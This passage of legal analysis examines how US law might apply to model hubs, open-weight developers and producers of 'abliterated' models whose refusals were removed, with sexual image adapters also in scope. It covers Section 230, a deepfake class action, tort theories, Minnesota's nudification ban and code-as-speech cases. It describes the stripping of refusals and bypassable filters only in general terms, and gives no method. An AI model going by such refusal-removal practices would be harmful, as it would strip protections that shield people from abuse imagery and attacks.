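The material-contribution test also matters to redistributors, since Section 230 protects users of a service as well as providers. The California Supreme Court held in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) that this protection covers a person who reposts someone else's words online. Someone like mradermacher, who compresses models made by others, could argue that compression contributes nothing to the removal of the refusals. Section 230 would still not cover anything the redistributor wrote on the model card. Goldman reports that in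 2025 a federal judge in Missouri refused to protect a state senator for words the senator had added when reposting a false accusation. The producer of the altered weights and the developer of the base model have no such defence for their own weights, because each created them.

A claimant can also avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of the service instead of its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash argued that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because Snap could have fixed the filter without changing anything its users posted. Massachusetts' highest court took a similar approach in April 2026 when it let the state's case over Instagram's allegedly addictive features proceed (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*,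 2026).

The most useful design case for a hub may be *Doe v. X*, in which two boys sued over sexual images of them that had stayed on Twitter. Berg (2025), in *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X*, reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked their claim that the company had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking, but allowed claims for negligence and for a defective reporting system. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in May 2026. A woman who could not get a hub to process her complaint about an adapter that makes nude images of her might sue over the complaints system. She could not simply call the adapter's presence a design defect, because the remedy would again be to delete somebody else's file.

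### Exceptions, and laws made by states

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so a federal prosecutor could charge a hub that knowingly took part in a crime, but would have to prove the required state of mind. The exception does not help the clinic, since the Second Circuit held in *Force* that it does not cover civil suits, even those based on a criminal statute.

Section 230 also exempts intellectual property law. A copyright owner could sue a hub over weights that reproduce a protected work, subject to copyright law's own system of notices and removals. People depicted by sexual adapters may have a more promising claim under the right of publicity, which lets them object to commercial use of their name or likeness. The Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that the exception covers this state-law right, while the Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal intellectual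 property. Section 230 could therefore block an actress's claim in California but not in Pennsylvania, though she would still have to prove that a freely downloadable adapter involved the kind of use that the state's law forbids.

The sex-trafficking exception, which Congress added in 2018, allows some civil claims and state prosecutions if the underlying conduct amounts to trafficking or to promoting prostitution. Storing a model that produces sexual images would not ordinarily be either. Another exception, for communications privacy law, has little to do with weights.

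States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230 but not those that conflict with it, and judges have disagreed about laws on election deepfakes. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that a federal judge ruled against a law requiring platforms to remove such material within 72 hours of a report, because it conflicted with Section 230. In Minnesota, another federal judge rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides a state law against sharing election deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Minnesota's law punishes people who share a deepfake knowingly and with a harmful purpose. A state law ordering hubs to delete abliterated models would be closer to California's, which told platforms what to remove.

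### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

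Hugging Face probably counts as a covered platform, but the Act applies to images. If an uploader illustrates an adapter's page with fake nude pictures of a real woman, she can require the hub to remove the pictures, but probably not the adapter, the file that lets others make more.

She could argue that an adapter is itself a visual depiction. The Act borrows its definition of that term from child protection law, where it includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and an adapter is stored data that yields images with the right software. But the definition seems to be aimed at things like an encoded photograph, which converts into one particular picture. An adapter contains no particular picture and produces nothing without a base model and a prompt. No court appears to have ruled on the point. The Act imposes no requirements concerning abliterated language models,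 which produce text.

### Proposals to keep, narrow or repeal Section 230

The biggest change in 2026 was the Ninth Circuit's ruling on 10 August that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that, as a result, a company whose defence fails at the start cannot appeal until the trial court has finished. That month, in a separate Nevada case, Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to interpret the statute.

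Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, argues that early dismissal was the whole point of Section 230, because a small service can't afford to win a long case. EFF, a digital rights group, expects companies to respond to baseless threats by deleting lawful speech. A hub earns almost nothing from an abliterated model, so a single credible lawsuit could lead it to delete thousands of them, including those that security researchers use. Cistulli, in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, adds that broad cuts to the statute would hurt start-ups most and leave large companies with less competition.

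Those who want a narrower law reply that companies have stretched a rule about other people's posts to cover their own products. In *Sanity Prevails*, McBrien (2025), a lawyer at EPIC, welcomed the *EZ Lynk* decision on this ground. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it should not protect AI chatbots, as Brown Political Review notes. Excluding chatbots would leave intact a hub's protection for the files it stores.

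Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023. The American Action Forum describes it as removing Section 230 protection from claims involving the "use or provision" of generative AI. A hub that distributes weights arguably provides generative AI even if it never runs a model, so the bill could have exposed a hub to liability for only storing an attacker's file. Critics said the bill would harm American innovation, and it did not pass.

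A bill that Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025 would make large social media platforms liable for some injuries caused by their recommendation algorithms, but it would do little about hubs. The White House's framework of March 2026 recommends that states not hold AI developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Tran points out that this could protect developers without settling what Section 230 covers. Its effect would depend heavily on whether "developer" included a producer who had removed a model's refusals, and the term might not include hubs. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft intended to make developers easier to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

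Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham went further in December 2025 with a bill to repeal Section 230 after a two-year delay. The delay would give Congress a deadline for writing a replacement. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in mid-November 2026 senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

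Repealing Section 230 would not automatically make hubs liable for de-aligned models, but it could revive a problem that Congress wrote the law to solve. Before 1996, as Cistulli recounts, one court declined to treat CompuServe as the publisher of defamatory material on its service, while another treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated users' posts. Under a similar rule, a hub that reviewed its models and missed a dangerous one could be at greater legal risk than a hub that did no review.

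## The lawsuit against Stability AI and SpaceXAI

A claimant who overcomes a Section 230 defence must still prove that the defendant committed a tort, and judges have said little about how American tort law applies to downloadable weights. A class action in California may change this, because one of its two defendants, Stability AI, publishes image models that anyone can download.

### The plaintiffs and their claims

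On 16 March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's company xAI in federal court. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Baehr-Jones et al., 2026) alleges that xAI released its image generator, Grok, without the safeguards its competitors use, and that xAI's technology turned real photographs of the girls into child sexual abuse images. In July, their lawyers added two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion (Michigan Public, 2026). By then xAI had become SpaceXAI.

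The two new plaintiffs' allegations concern only Grok. According to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, Jane Doe 4's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph, taken when she was about 11. SpaceXAI sent one report about her to the national clearing house for such cases. The company allegedly left out the abusive images and the stepfather's IP address, and did not supply the address when investigators asked for it. In Jane Doe 5's case, a classmate's adult relative used a picture from her eighth-grade graduation.

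Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms bringing the suit, describes two proposed nationwide classes. One covers people whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual images with Grok, and the other covers people whose photographs were put through apps built on Stability's models.

The March complaint contained 13 claims, all against xAI. In three, the plaintiffs alleged that the company produced, distributed and possessed the images, and sued under Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child exploitation crimes sue for damages. They brought another claim under the Trafficking Victims Protection Act, alleging that xAI profited from a sex-trafficking venture. Two more relied on California statutes about unfair business practices and the commercial use of a person's likeness.

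The remaining seven claims came from general injury law. Two alleged defective design, one under strict liability and the other under negligence. Others alleged that xAI had carelessly performed a safety task it had taken on, had breached a statutory duty to report abuse, and had caused emotional distress both negligently and intentionally. The last claim was public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. According to WHYY, the amended suit seeks compensation and stronger guardrails, and its claims include production of abuse images, trafficking, negligence, defective design and nuisance.

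Neither company answered WHYY's request for comment, and no court appears to have decided whether the claims are legally sound. The reported rulings are procedural and come from a parallel suit that adults brought over Grok deepfakes. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause that case or send it to Texas. SpaceXAI has also argued that its terms of service bind those plaintiffs. According to KQED, they replied that the company could not show which sign-up screen each of them had seen. A similar argument would do little for Stability, because its licence binds the people who download a model, not the children in the pictures.

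### What the case against Stability rests on

The claims against Stability depend almost entirely on its release of model weights. Grok runs on SpaceXAI's computers, so the plaintiffs can say that the company itself made each image, stored it and sent it to a customer. They say the same about images made through outside apps that pay to use Grok. Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026) explains that xAI's servers allegedly did the work for those apps too. When an app runs its own copy of Stable Diffusion, Stability sees neither the request nor the result. The plaintiffs would struggle to argue that Stability possessed or distributed an image that was never on its computers, so claims about its decision to publish a dangerous model fit better.

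CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* summarises the allegations against Stability. The company allegedly released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that the training data included child abuse images. Its filter was meant to block such output, but other developers could make modified versions that bypassed it. Stable Diffusion 2.0 had stronger protections, partly because Stability had removed sexual material from the training data. After users complained, Stability allegedly loosened the protections in its next release. Researchers cited by WHYY found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a later model produced a higher proportion of sexual content.

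Altered versions made by other people are therefore relevant, but the plaintiffs may not need to rely on them, because their main accusation is that Stability weakened its own safeguards. In the sentence that connects Stability to the three Tennessee plaintiffs, the lawsuit alleges only that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". As quoted by WHYY, that sentence doesn't specify a version or mention any alteration. If the app ran one of the later releases as Stability published it, the alleged fault is Stability's own. If it ran a derivative that a stranger had trained on pornography, the case would look much more like one about a de-aligned model. If it used version 1.5, Stability could also point to its statement that another company, Runway, released that version.

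A ruling that Stability was wrong to loosen its safeguards would not apply to most developers of the original models from which abliterated versions are made. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3-Flash with its refusals in place, and other people removed them.

### Negligence

In California, people generally owe a duty to take reasonable care in what they do, but usually have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The plaintiffs will say that Stability acted by publishing a dangerous model, Stability will say that it merely failed to stop criminals, and much depends on which description the court accepts. Courts in other states may be less receptive to the plaintiffs' argument. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty to take reasonable care in marketing and distributing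 their guns.

The producer of an abliterated model has also acted, and more deliberately, because it set out to remove the refusals. A hub has done much less. If it ignores a specific complaint, the danger becomes easier to foresee, but a claimant must still persuade the court that the hub had a duty to address it.

Foreseeability is the plaintiffs' strongest element. Courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the particular crime, and a Stanford study had found abuse images in the training data by 2023. Stability AI has also promised, in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, to source its training data responsibly and to keep its protections effective against new kinds of misuse. These promises do not set the legal standard, but a jury could treat them as evidence of what a careful company would do. Stability can point out that some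 of them concern "our platforms", which do not include a model on a stranger's computer.

Causation will be harder to prove. WPLN's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* reported in March that the perpetrator had not used Grok or X directly, and that the plaintiffs blamed a third-party app powered by xAI's model. The plaintiffs have since added that the app relied on Stability's tools. Both claims can be true because an app can use several models, but each company now has an obvious reason to blame the other. The California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948) might help the plaintiffs. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit him, and the court required each shooter to prove that the shot was not his.

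The clinic in the earlier ransomware example would have more trouble, because it would have to show that the attacker used this particular model and would not have succeeded without it. Hugging Face hosts thousands of abliterated models, so any one producer can argue that the attacker would have picked another. By contrast, investigators told Jane Doe 4 that her stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models.

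The defendants will also argue that the user's crime broke the chain of causation. American courts often accept this argument, but not where the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to someone else's house cannot escape liability by pointing to the burglary. The same reasoning can apply to alteration. If a release was careless because people would strip the model's safeguards, the stripping does not excuse the developer. Still, harm done with an abliterated GLM-5.3-Flash requires two deliberate choices after Z.ai's, one by the producer and one by the user. The producer can point only to the user's choice, and would therefore find it harder to avoid liability.

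Courts seldom award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, so the clinic might recover nothing for a week's lost income. A patient injured because doctors could not open a file would have a better claim.

### Product liability

Strict product liability applies only to products. The usual American definition covers tangible goods and anything else distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that an algorithm that helped judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was not distributed commercially.

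More recent rulings favour claimants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Weights are hard to classify. They are intangible, but nobody reads them for their ideas, and every downloader gets the same mass-produced file. A court that accepts the distinction in *Garcia* could well treat them as a product when the complaint is about missing safeguards.

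Strict liability can apply even when a product is not sold. It extends to businesses that distribute products in other ways, which is why a company can be liable for a free sample. Stability publishes models as part of a business, whereas a hobbyist who uploads an abliterated model for free probably falls outside the rule. This is odd, since the hobbyist removed the safeguards, but strict liability developed to regulate commerce.

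Many states hold shops strictly liable for what they sell, and model hubs would resemble shops in some ways. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for an exploding laptop battery that another company had sold through its site. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the parcel. Hugging Face also stores and delivers models, but it charges nothing for an ordinary download, so it resembles a shop much less than Amazon does.

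To prove a design defective, claimants usually need to show that a safer one was available. The March complaint listed about a dozen safeguards that the plaintiffs called industry standards, including filters on prompts, hidden instructions to the model and checks on finished images. Most of these work only while the company runs the model, since someone with the weights can leave them out. Removing sexual material from the training data, by contrast, changes the weights themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that the plaintiffs in the adults' case say Grok could not have made the deepfakes if xAI had filtered its training data.

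Stability had already built such a model, Stable Diffusion 2.0. It is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because Stability can hardly call a design impossible after releasing it. Stability can argue that version 2.0 served lawful users badly, and that anyone could restore what was missing with further training. The plaintiffs might reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined person can defeat it.

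Safer designs for language models are less well established. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. Trained refusals are much easier to remove. But doing the same for hacking would be difficult without also removing much of the knowledge that makes a model useful to programmers and cybersecurity defenders.

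Alteration is a separate obstacle for claimants. The March complaint included the standard allegation that nobody had substantially changed Grok between its release and its distribution. Nobody could allege that about an abliterated model. The effect varies by state. Tennessee excuses a manufacturer if an *unforeseeable* alteration made the product dangerous, so a developer that knows people routinely strip refusals could not rely on that rule. New York law has been more favourable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the state's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer liable, even though the manufacturer knew that customers did this. The court did not expect manufacturers to make safety features that nobody could get around. That would help Z.ai a great deal, though a claimant could argue that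 a model published under a licence to alter it is meant to be altered.

The producer cannot use the alteration defence, because it designed the alteration. A producer that runs a business could therefore be in a worse position than the base developer.

### Aiding and abetting

A claimant could instead accuse the developer, producer or hub of helping the user commit the wrong. The Supreme Court has made such claims hard to win in three recent cases.

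In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and the companies had treated the group like any other user. They knew in general that terrorists used their sites, but had not set out to help with the attack. A hub that stores an abliterated model on the same terms as three million others is in a similar position.

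The defendants in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) were in a position closer to that of a base developer. Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, because tolerating a known misuse is not the same as wanting it. Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not made serial numbers harder to remove, but the Court said that failing to do so, when no law required it, did not amount to joining in the crime. A developer could make the same argument about refusals that are easy to remove.

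Both cases involved particular federal statutes, as did *Cox v. Sony* (2026), and state courts can interpret their own law differently. In *Cox*, a copyright case, record companies had won $1 billion from an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. The Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability. It held that knowing about the infringement was not enough and that the provider must have intended it. A claimant can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use.

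*Cox* could apply directly to a hub in a copyright suit. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars, has sued Hugging Face, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 pictures. If EVOX argues that Hugging Face is liable for what others did with the models, it would have to meet the *Cox* test.

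Outside copyright, tailoring still helps distinguish the models on a hub. An abliterated language model has many lawful uses, so publishing one does not by itself show that the producer wanted any crime to happen. An adapter that makes nude images of one named woman has hardly any lawful use without her consent, and its maker can't plausibly claim to be indifferent to how people use it. By promoting a model's ability to write ransomware, dealignai comes closer to encouraging crime than a producer who only reports a refusal rate. The clinic would probably still need to connect that encouragement to the attack on its records, for example with evidence that the attacker had asked the producer for help.

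### Whether open-weight developers should pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers of the most advanced systems should be strictly liable for the harm they cause, because a company will take too many risks if it keeps the benefits while others bear the losses. On this view, a developer that releases weights should pay for the foreseeable harm, particularly since it gave up the ability to recall the weights.

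The usual reply is that open-weight developers cannot control what people do with a model after downloading it. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that liability for downstream harm could deter developers from releasing open models at all. Universities and small companies would then lose tools they can inspect and adapt, and the largest closed developers would face less competition. On Weil's argument, developers who cannot control a product after release have more reason to take care before releasing it. But this assumes that the release made the harm more likely. If a criminal could have used an equally capable foreign model, suing an American developer would compensate the victim but prevent little crime.

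Negligence offers a compromise because it requires only reasonable precautions. A court could hold Stability liable for abandoning a safeguard it had already built, without making every open-weight developer liable for any crime committed with its models. But juries would be deciding what was reasonable years after a release, with little technical agreement to guide them.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" covers people who remove a model's safety training, though they can still contest foreseeability and causation.

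Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products, ending the argument about whether software counts as one, and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A company that deployed another developer's system would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system. Removing a model's refusals looks like a substantial modification, but a hobbyist who only publishes the altered weights might argue that this isn't deployment.

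## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and the free-speech challenge

The AI LEAD Act would help people sue after an AI product had injured them. Minnesota went further in May 2026, when it became the first American state to ban the supply of "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary picture of someone into a realistic nude. Someone suing under this law would not have to prove that the supplier was careless or that the tool was defective. xAI says the ban violates the First Amendment, and on 2 October a federal appeals court put the ban on hold while the company pursues its case.

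### What the law prohibits

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not let a user access, download or use the service to nudify a picture or video, and they must not nudify one on the user's behalf. No one may advertise or promote a service that does this.

To "nudify" an image is to alter or generate it so that it shows an intimate part not shown in the original image of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. The ban applies even if the supplier doesn't know what the user is doing, the person depicted hasn't objected, and the user never shows the result to anyone.

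The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The law exempts tools that depend on the user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial skill and judgement in directing, shaping or controlling the output. This exemption protects ordinary photo-editing software.

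Legislators heard from three women whom the same man had targeted. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), one testified that a friend of over 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. He made pornographic images and videos of her and more than 80 other women. The state argues that the injury happens when the tool makes the image, so laws against sharing such images come too late. Those laws also depend on somebody finding the image and identifying its maker, and more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

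### Downloadable models and the sites that host them

The words "software" and "download" suggest that legislators meant to cover more than websites, but the law is hard to apply to model weights. The producer of an adapter that makes nude images of real women could argue that a file of numbers is not software, because it does nothing until the user loads it into a separate program along with a base model. A court might answer that the same is true of any plug-in. The producer could also argue that it does not control copies that others have downloaded. But the law forbids allowing the download, and the producer still controls the page that offers the file when the download happens.

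The exemption for technical skill probably would not help this producer either. Installing and running a model at home takes some skill, but only skill in shaping the picture counts under the definition, and a user who loads an adapter and types a short prompt contributes little of that. The developer of a general-purpose image model has a better claim to the exemption when a user repaints a photograph with it section by section, because that user contributes more.

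Developers of open-weight image models would still have reason to worry, because liability under the law does not depend on whether they know about the misuse. Erin Maye Quade, who led the bill in the state senate, said the law "simply requires that apps, platforms, and websites have the nudification functions turned off", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law*. xAI can turn those functions off in Grok, but Stability AI can't do so in copies of Stable Diffusion that other people already have.

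A model hub owns a website, but a person who downloads an adapter and runs it at home makes the image without using that website. The attorney general would have to argue that the hub "controls" the adapter because it can delete the file. The law fits browser applications such as Hugging Face's Spaces much better, since users make the images on the site itself. Section 230, which the law leaves intact, would probably protect a hub that only stores the file. Abliterated language models fall outside the ban because they produce text.

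### xAI's suit

xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July and then, on 4 September, a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement for the rest of the lawsuit. Frank's main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. A company that truly feared irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly", Frank wrote, in a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports.

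A court may deny a request of this kind if the challenger waited too long. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the state's law on election deepfakes because a legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months (*Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). xAI waited less than three months and sued before the nudification law took effect. Techdirt founder Masnick calls that a perfectly ordinary amount of time to prepare a constitutional challenge (*Judge: Losing Your First Amendment Rights Is No Longer “Irreparable”*, 2026).

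xAI appealed at once. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, but the Eighth Circuit did so on 2 October, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts normally grant such orders only to a party with a reasonable chance of winning, so the judges probably saw some merit in xAI's position. Nobody can tell whether that was on free speech or only on the delay. The US Justice Department has also backed the company (The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*).

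The order may not protect every supplier from every claim. xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against itself, although press reports describe the whole law as on hold. The attorney general is also the only defendant, and an order against that office might not prevent a victim from suing.

### The objections and the state's reply

Much of the criticism of the nudification ban concerns the limits it lacks. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an earlier state law against sharing private sexual images. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law that restricts speech to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, explains that the earlier law survived because it covered only intentional sharing without consent, in circumstances where the person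 expected privacy, and because it had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism and medical treatment. The nudification ban has none of these limits.

The ban also borrows a broad definition of intimate parts from the state's sexual assault law. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) list the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator whom Masnick quotes, reads this to mean that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini. xAI says the ban also covers shirtless men, medical and religious illustrations, and political parody.

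On consent, the state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and that the law only stops her from using a technology that other people mostly use for abuse. On intimate parts, it distinguishes a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo from a clothed man whom a tool has edited into one, because he never chose to appear that way. It adds that Minnesota's courts could read the definition narrowly. It also says the law exempts parody because it covers only nudified images realistic enough to deceive.

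The state's reply on parody is the weakest of these. A photorealistic picture of a shirtless politician could easily fool people and still make a political joke, and the state's fallback argument is that the person making the joke could use Photoshop. Its reply on consent is better, but there the state concedes that the law bans harmless images along with harmful ones. Minnesota's legislature could have avoided this by adding "without consent", and under strict scrutiny it would be hard to explain why it did not.

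The state's stronger argument concerns xAI's choice to challenge the whole law, which requires the company to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The company reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national clearing house for child abuse material. It gave no comparable figure for lawful images that the ban would block.

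The parties also dispute whether the ban regulates speech or conduct, which matters far more for model weights. xAI says the ban restricts speech because whether it applies depends on what a picture shows. The state says that Grok is a tool, that providing a tool is conduct, and that the images belong to the users. If the state is right, the ban would face intermediate scrutiny at most. Under that standard, the state would have to show that the ban serves a substantial interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary, but not that it is the least restrictive law possible.

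### When courts treat code as speech

American courts first considered whether software is speech in cases about encryption. The government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held this requirement unconstitutional, because cryptographers use source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to express ideas to one another. The panel stressed that it was not ruling on all software. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling has no binding force.

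The Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. But it added that code makes computers do things, and that courts should consider this when deciding how far the government may restrict code.

Weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than the code in both cases. An automatic process sets them, and nobody can read a list of several billion numbers to learn what its author thinks. Researchers such as Arditi do learn from studying weights, but that doesn't make weights speech, just as rocks aren't speech because geologists learn from them. The program Heretic has a much stronger claim than the models it produces, since a programmer can read its source code and learn how abliteration works.

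A free-speech challenge can fail even when people can read the code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the code did when run, a capability that it said "is not speech". The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about the copyright statute behind that order in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024). It compared selling a tool that defeats copy protection to selling lock picks to people who break into bookshops. Such a sale is not expression, even if the burglars want to read the books.

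Heretic resembles DeCSS, because both remove a restriction that someone else built in. An abliterated model is more like a film that DeCSS has unlocked, but copying the film usually infringes copyright, while Z.ai's licence allows anyone to publish an altered GLM-5.3-Flash. Congress has also banned trafficking in tools that defeat copy protection, but not in tools that remove a model's refusals.

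The most recent appeals ruling is the least favourable to publishers of weights. Defense Distributed, a Texas group, has fought since 2013 to publish files for making guns on 3D printers. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the group's challenge in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (opinion by Krause, 2026). The court accepted that the First Amendment can protect code, but held that the group had not alleged enough facts to show that its own files were expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026).

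In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

If other courts follow the Third Circuit, a producer of abliterated weights will have to explain what the weights express. It could point to its choice of training data, or argue, as Weidmann might, that removing refusals is a protest against a few companies deciding what AI may discuss. But the Supreme Court held in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that conduct does not become expressive merely because someone explains it. The weights therefore might not be protected speech, even though the producer's model card would be.

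Weights have a stronger free-speech claim than gun files in one respect, because a language model produces text that people read, while a gun file is used to print a gun. xAI relies on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The state answers that the newspaper was itself a speaker and xAI is not. But someone who runs a model at home to draft an essay is also a speaker, and a ban on weights would take away that person's tool. Courts have not settled how much protection a model's output deserves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's words as speech.

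### The test a ban on abliterated models would face

If a state made it an offence to publish a language model that gives bomb-making instructions, it would cite *Corley* and argue that the law regulates function. But DeCSS unlocks a DVD whatever the film is about, while this offence would depend on the subject of the model's answers. A court could well call that a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny. A ban on removing safeguards, whatever the topic, would look more neutral, but a challenger would point out that refusals themselves restrict which subjects a model will discuss.

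Minnesota's ban has the same weakness, since nobody can tell whether a tool nudifies without looking at what its pictures show. It is easier to defend in other respects. The state describes nudification as having almost no legitimate use, and compares it to a gun with its serial number scratched off. In *United States v. Price* (2024), the Fourth Circuit upheld a ban on such guns because it could think of no good reason for a law-abiding person to want one for self-defence. The comparison is weaker for a model whose refusals have been removed, because a court could easily think of good reasons to want one, such as security research.

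A ban could also fail intermediate scrutiny, because the government must show that its law would directly and materially reduce a real harm. That would be hard to show because altered models are so easy to copy and remake. If a court instead decided that weights are not speech, the state would need only a rational basis for the ban and would almost certainly win.

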